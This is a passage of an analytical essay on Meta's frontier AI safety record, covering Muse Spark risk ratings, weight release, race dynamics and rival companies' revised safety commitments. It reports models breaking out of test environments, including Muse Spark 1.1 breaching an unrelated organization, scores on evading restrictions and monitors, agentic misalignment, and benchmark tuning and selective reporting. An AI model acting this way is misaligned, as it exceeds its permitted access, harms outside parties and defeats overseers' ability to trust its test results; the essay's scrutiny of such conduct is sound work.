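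For chemical and biological weapons, Meta kept the pre-mitigation risk rating at high, adapted the safeguards to the API and measured a refusal rate of 97.7% on BioTIER. The loss-of-control rating stayed at "moderate or lower", though the model had moved closer to the abilities that concern Meta. Its score on a test of finding and getting around restrictions in its environment rose from 29.3% to 55.1%, about level with competing models. It also passed two of four challenges that required acting without a monitor noticing, up from one.

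### The breach in August

On August 5, 2026, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into the systems of an organization unrelated to the test during an evaluation of the model's hacking ability. The test was supposed to take place in a closed environment, but Irregular, which was running it, had misconfigured the environment and left the model with internet access. Meta has not named the organization.

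These details appear in a letter that US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent to Zuckerberg two days later, citing Reuters, The Guardian and the BBC. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused similar breaches, and the letter describes the three companies' cases as the first of their kind to be publicly confirmed. The incident therefore suggests that the industry's testing methods had not kept up with what the models could do, and isn't evidence that Meta was more careless than its main rivals.

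Irregular made the immediate mistake, but Meta shares the responsibility because it supplied the model and hired Irregular to test it. The senator asked who at Meta could approve running a model with weaker safeguards. Meta has a good reason to run such tests, since it can't measure a model's risk before mitigations without switching some of them off. But during the test, the closed environment is the main protection for everyone else, and a single error can remove it. The framework's ratings and limits mostly concern whether a model is safe to release, and they did nothing to prevent harm at this earlier stage.

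Blunt Rochester called the three companies' cases "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior". "Malicious" may be too strong, because the model's assignment was to break into something and it may have treated the outside organization as part of the exercise. The letter itself asks Meta what the model was apparently trying to do, what instructions it had, and whether the test's design encouraged the attack.

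Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, a test of realistic attacks, yet it broke into a real organization. Some real targets are much easier than the test. In hindsight, Meta seems to have been right not to rule out a high cyber rating in July. But the breach provides little evidence about how well the public version's safeguards work, because Meta's refusal training and filters are meant to stop customers from giving the model this kind of task.

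Blunt Rochester credited Meta with sharing its preliminary findings and asked for a written reply by September 7. The most useful answers, if Meta provides them, would be when it first noticed the attack, whether anyone was watching the test as it ran, and whether any of its models had gained unauthorized access before. Meta's own framework also gives a major incident as an example of what should lead to a prompt update of a model's safety report.

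### Muse Wonder

Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, released on October 12, needed a new preparedness report. The framework requires one when Meta trains a new frontier model from scratch, and Meta said in its launch post for Muse Wonder that both models build on larger and stronger base models than Muse Spark 1.3. At launch, though, Meta had published only the model card.

The missing report mattered more than in April. Muse Spark was at first a chat assistant that could do little on its own. Meta released Muse Wonder directly to developers through the API, and its programming tool, Muse Code, offered both models. Meta advertised the models' ability to keep working on long tasks, try other approaches when something blocks them, and check with the user before taking important actions. These abilities make a model useful as an agent, and Meta's tests for cyberattacks and loss of control are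 meant to measure them.

A model card can be enough for a customer who wants to know the final rating, but it is less useful to someone who wants to check it. Most of the weaknesses described above, such as the easy attacks on BioTIER and the way Meta counted the effects of evaluation awareness, are visible only because the April report was so detailed.

### From open weights to closed models

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, a change that Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot. Zuckerberg wrote the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica. Meta has since given developers access to Muse Spark 1.1 and the Muse Wonder models but did not offer the weights of either.

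Meta's final safety ratings for Muse Spark depend on users not having the model's weights. Someone who downloaded them could retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without Meta's monitoring. The retrained copy would be something like the helpful-only version that Meta rated high risk. In the April report, Meta says it did not test the effects of retraining the model for harmful purposes, because it assumed that users would not have the weights.

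Meta's current rules would require it to make the dangerous knowledge very difficult to recover, even with further training, before publishing the weights. Training the model to refuse requests for that knowledge would not be enough. Meta also lists a move from closed to open release as a reason to update a model's safety report.

This doesn't show that Meta closed its models for safety reasons. It released the new rules and its first closed flagship model on the same day, and either decision could have influenced the other. Opening Muse Spark might also have added less danger than its high rating suggests, because a model anyone can download did about as well on the bottleneck tests. But it would have given attackers a second capable model without working safeguards. Any open Muse model will probably have to be considerably weaker than Meta's best, or lack the knowledge that led to the high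 rating.

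## Did being behind make Meta take more safety risk?

Being behind probably made Meta take more safety risk in one respect. Meta published much less about its tests for dangerous abilities with Llama 4 than it had nine months earlier, when it was nearly level with the leaders, and the rush to catch up was probably part of the reason. The evidence that being behind affected its other safety decisions is much weaker. Meta's disclosures improved greatly in 2026 while it was still five to seven months behind, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which were ahead of it, also weakened their promises to hold models back.

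It is plausible that being behind made Meta take more safety risk. Risk tests and safeguards take time, staff and computing power that a company could use to build a better model, and a company that is behind has more reason to cut back on them.

### What a race model predicts

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a simple mathematical model. Each of *n* teams has a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first very powerful AI. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward rivals. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is

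$$s=\frac{x}{en-e+1}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With five teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), a team with a capability of 4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.2. The weaker team takes more risk.

However, AI companies can see much of each other's progress, and the prediction changes if every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. If it leads by 0.5 and *e* is 1, it chooses 0.5. The second team could draw level only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain, so it gains nothing by trying. In this version, a close follower makes the leader less careful, while a distant one has little effect on any team. Meta's recovery would then be more reason to worry about Anthropic and OpenAI than about Meta.

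The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits Meta poorly, since it can profit from a second-best AI model and could do harm by releasing one. The model is mainly useful for showing that, even in theory, being behind does not always make a company less careful.

### Other explanations for the same conduct

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Being behind | Meta's safety practice gets worse as the gap grows, and is worse than the leaders' |
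| Practices common to all developers | The leaders make similar choices at about the same time |
| Advertising revenue and founder control | Meta resists outside pressure whatever its rank |
| Older habits | Meta behaved the same way before it fell behind |
| New legal duties | Changes follow the wording and dates of new laws, and are stronger where the law is stricter |

Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes. Both protect Meta from critics, but the advertising revenue also means Meta can survive without selling a model, so falling behind should be less of a threat to it than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

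By Epoch AI's measure, Meta was one month behind in July 2024 and seven months behind in April 2025, and its 2026 models up to August have stayed five to seven months behind. The growing gap could easily explain a change in Meta's conduct between July 2024 and April 2025, but a large change since then needs another cause, because the gap has hardly moved.

### From Llama 3.1 to Llama 4

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the technical paper for Meta's July 2024 release of Llama 3.1, described two experiments on dangerous uses. In one, 62 Meta employees attempted simulated cyberattacks with and without the model. In the other, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Meta reported no significant uplift from the model in either. With Llama 4, Meta published no technical paper and no quantitative results for either kind of risk.

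This decline is the best evidence that falling behind affected Meta's safety practice. It came as the gap widened, it reversed an earlier habit, and no law required it. Al-Dahle also said that Meta had released the Llama 4 models as soon as they were ready, which suggests that the company did not want to wait for a paper.

But companies ahead of Meta were careless about publication that spring too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish its model card. Meta may also have repeated the experiments without publishing the results, in which case outsiders lost information but the risk stayed the same. The danger from Llama 4 was probably small anyway, since stronger open models were already available.

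The 2025 framework is harder to attribute to Meta being behind. Meta wrote it after o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had come out, and its comparisons with rivals' models suited a company in that position. But OpenAI, which was ahead, also drew on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised ten days after the Llama 4 launch, uses five tests to decide which risks to track, including "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", and credits Meta's framework as one of its influences.

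OpenAI did tighten the "net new" test. The test now compares a danger with what people could do using tools from around 2021, "without access to frontier AI". Meta's 2026 framework uses almost the same phrase, but says "general-purpose AI" instead of "frontier AI". Meta may have taken its most important improvement from OpenAI rather than from California's law, which has a similar provision. Either way, Meta adopted a rule that made its own models easier to classify as dangerous, even though it was behind.

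### Meta's wider safety record

Critics often cite Meta's plan to automate most of its product risk reviews. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported from internal documents that AI would soon handle up to 90% of these reviews. Previously, human reviewers had to approve new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before release. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has complied. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results.

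The reviews deal mostly with privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or violent content, rather than catastrophic risk. One possible link to catastrophic risk is that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas including "AI safety", though Allyn and Bond do not explain what that category covers. Meta's 2026 framework still requires a companywide risk review before each launch of a frontier model, but it is unclear whether AI now does any of that work.

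The timing doesn't fit a reaction to Llama 4's reception, because Meta's chief privacy officer for product, Michel Protti, described the new approach in an internal post in March 2025, before the launch. Competition played a part, but the rivals that Allyn and Bond name include TikTok and Snap as well as OpenAI, so the pressure was on Meta's whole business. The plan also came soon after Meta ended its fact-checking program and loosened its hate speech rules. Meta left decisions about products and data in the European Union with its Irish headquarters, so users there may have kept more protection, as one would expect if the law matters more than Meta's rank in AI.

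Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025 did concern frontier risk. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The code also covers transparency and copyright, and Meta objected that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which Meta could also have done.

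Meta therefore did less than the leaders, which fits the claim. However, its quarrel with European regulators began before the gap opened. In July 2024, when it was one month behind, Meta had already said it would keep its next multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) out of the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Meta's existing resistance to European regulation, and a founder who could withstand the criticism, explain the refusal at least as well as a need to catch up.

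Two weeks after the refusal, Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence". He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. In February, Meta had called open-sourcing AI "not optional". The letter also concerned frontier risk, and it pointed toward more caution while Meta was far behind. But it committed Meta to very little, and a company planning to start selling its models would have had a commercial reason to write the same thing.

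In August 2025, Reuters reported on internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI. Its testers found that the assistant helped teenagers plan suicide and drug use, and that its companion characters pretended to be real people. The assistant also refused to answer some harmless questions about friendship.

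These failures were serious, but neither concerned catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It is also unclear whether they were connected to the AI race. A company may loosen a chatbot's rules to keep people talking, which would help Meta's advertising business whether or not its models led the field. Meta changed the guidelines as soon as a journalist asked about them, so it does respond to outside pressure despite its founder's control.

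The testers' findings have a practical bearing on frontier safety because Meta's moderate rating for Muse Spark depended on Meta AI refusing dangerous requests and on other systems noticing worrying behavior over time. In August 2025, the assistant was bad at both with teenagers in crisis. The underlying model has changed since, but the failures are a reason to want proof that such safeguards work in long, ordinary conversations as well as on test questions.

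The evidence from the Muse app in September 2026 is more mixed. ClawBeat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Safety Without Asking Rivals to Pause* (2026), an AI-generated summary of another outlet's article, attributes the delay to a test that exposed private photos. That is thin evidence, and Zuckerberg had an interest in presenting the delay as responsible. On launch day Meta published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a long account of the app's design meant to help users judge how far to trust it. Less than three weeks later, Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) described a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, the private computer on which the agent works. An outside researcher had found the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program. Both problems concern privacy and security, and a leading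 company could have had them too.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their promises

In April 2026, Meta replaced "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations" in its AI safety framework. Two of the leading AI companies had already revised their own safety commitments, so the change doesn't necessarily show that Meta felt too far behind to stop.

OpenAI revised its framework first, in April 2025. Fortune reported that it had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. The new version drops the medium level and allows OpenAI to release a model at the "High" level once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger. This changes less in practice than it seems to, because OpenAI (2023) had applied the old limit to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI still promises to "halt further development" at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

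OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the release has happened, announce the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

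Anthropic went further. Its earlier policy said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if it couldn't build them. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, drops that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its commitment to delay a highly capable model now applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe.

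Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, point out that the old promise was already conditional. Since 2024, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it had always had that freedom, and a promise is useful because it limits such discretion.

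| Company and date | Earlier promise | New promise | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release nothing above medium risk after safeguards | Release High models only with sufficient safeguards; halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate ones | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system with weaker ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if it can't keep risk acceptable | Delay highly capable models if clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors are demonstrably safe | Central to both commitments |
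| Meta, April 2026 | Stop developing a critical-risk model that it can't make safe | Develop such a model only with validated safeguards | Meta removed the comparison from its list of dangers and its critical threshold, but kept it in its uplift studies |

All three companies softened the language about stopping, so Meta's rank can't fully explain its wording. Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Meta may have done so, but it published its version six weeks after Anthropic's, which is a short time to rewrite a framework. On paper, Meta still promises more than Anthropic does, because it must not continue with a critical-risk model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals do.

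The last column is even harder to reconcile with the claim. A company that is behind gains the most from a rule that excuses any danger its rivals have already created. Meta had such a rule and removed most of it, while two companies ahead of it were making their own rules depend more on what competitors did.

None of this rules out an effect from competition, which may well have weakened every developer's promises. Anthropic openly gives competition as the reason for its revision, and its policy ties its willingness to delay to whether it is ahead. Weaker promises across the industry would be a serious problem, but a different one from a trailing company taking risks that the leaders would refuse. Weak governance is also common among companies of every rank. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve developers, including Meta, no credit for internal audits, and more than half got none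 for having an executive in charge of risk.

The events of August 2026 give the claim some support. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) adds that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level and described stronger safeguards for its release. Meta disclosed a breach by Muse Spark 1.1 in the same month, but there are no public reports that Meta paused training.

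OpenAI, a leader, slowed down and Meta apparently did not, but the two companies faced different dangers. OpenAI believed its model could attack many well-protected systems without human guidance, whereas Muse Spark 1.1 almost always failed in tests of realistic attacks. Being behind also delays when a company must choose between safety and progress. Meta hasn't publicly reported a critical-risk model, so nobody knows whether it would stop if it had one.

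### Meta's conduct in 2026

Meta was nearly as far behind its competitors in 2026 as it had been with Llama 4 in April 2025. Yet it published far more about its risk tests than it had then, and in July it added safeguards against cyberattacks because it couldn't rule out a high risk rating. This suggests that the size of the gap didn't determine how careful Meta was.

New legal duties explain the timing better, since California's law had taken effect three months before Meta's new framework. Other developers responded to the new rules too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its voluntary policy, covers loss of control, reporting safety incidents to outside bodies, and approving changes. But the law doesn't explain Meta's caution about cyberattacks in July, which it didn't require.

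Two decisions fit the claim better. Meta released Muse Spark with a misalignment score just under a lenient limit, and released Muse Wonder before its full preparedness report was ready. The first decision probably added little danger, because in April Meta could keep Muse Spark from acting on its own. The second came in October, when Meta believed it had reached the frontier and one widely used index put it 2 points behind the leader. A company that takes risks because it is far behind should have been in less of a hurry by then. If Meta did release Muse Wonder before the report was ready because it was in a hurry, the reason looks more like a close race than being far behind. The public-information version of the race model treats a close race as more dangerous.

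### From flattering benchmarks to safety tests

Another argument against Meta would apply even if it had not been behind. Meta advertised a leaderboard score from a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to please voters, and it now chooses, runs and reports most of the tests used to decide whether its models are dangerous. Someone who believes Meta would mislead the public about a leaderboard has some reason to expect it to do the same about a biological weapons test.

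All the leading developers largely grade themselves. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic, too, will "effectively be grading its own homework". Meta is different because it has been caught giving a misleading impression of a test result. Misleading people about safety would mean making a model look weaker or more harmless than it is, but Meta could use the same methods. It could test many variants and report the safest, or train a model to behave well on the test it expects.

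Luck could matter for only one of Muse Spark's published scores, its result on the Agentic Misalignment test, where the standard error was about 2.5 percentage points. If Meta had tested 27 equally bad variants and reported the lowest score, that score would have been about 5 points below the true rate on average, enough to turn 52% or 53% into the reported 47.7%. There is no evidence that Meta did this. On BioTIER, picking the best of 27 variants would add at most about 4 points to the score of a model near the 80% limit. Muse Spark scored 98%, which must reflect a real difference in behavior or training aimed at such questions.

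Meta's defenders can reply that different people now run the work. That defense is much weaker if the company's incentives caused the Llama 4 affair than if a few managers did. Zuckerberg is still in charge, and he spoke about the tuned version of Maverick as a minor matter. Wang also has more to gain from a favorable safety rating than Al-Dahle did, because Meta was unlikely to hold back a Llama 4-generation model for its dangers.

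Meta now withholds tests from its training teams. This is a better response because it prevents the kind of tuning Meta used on LMArena, but managers can still choose which results to publish.

The most convincing evidence that Meta wasn't picking flattering results is that it published some that made it look bad, including Muse Spark's poor scores for misalignment and resistance to attacks. Otherwise it would have left these out or rerun the tests. Meta may have been honest partly because California now forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the results are just as informative either way.

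Meta may still present its results somewhat too favorably, since its summary made the effects of evaluation awareness look rarer than they were. That is a much smaller fault than advertising the score of a different model, and readers could find it because Meta had published the details.

The benchmark affair should therefore make outsiders insist on checking Meta's safety results, but it isn't good evidence that the results are false. Anyone with API access can now easily check some of them, such as how often Muse Spark 1.1 refuses dangerous requests, which would expose a switch like the one Meta made with Maverick. The ratings before mitigations are much harder to verify because they depend on a helpful-only version that only Meta and its chosen testers can use. If Meta failed to bring out that version's full abilities, the model would look safer than it is, and nobody outside could tell.
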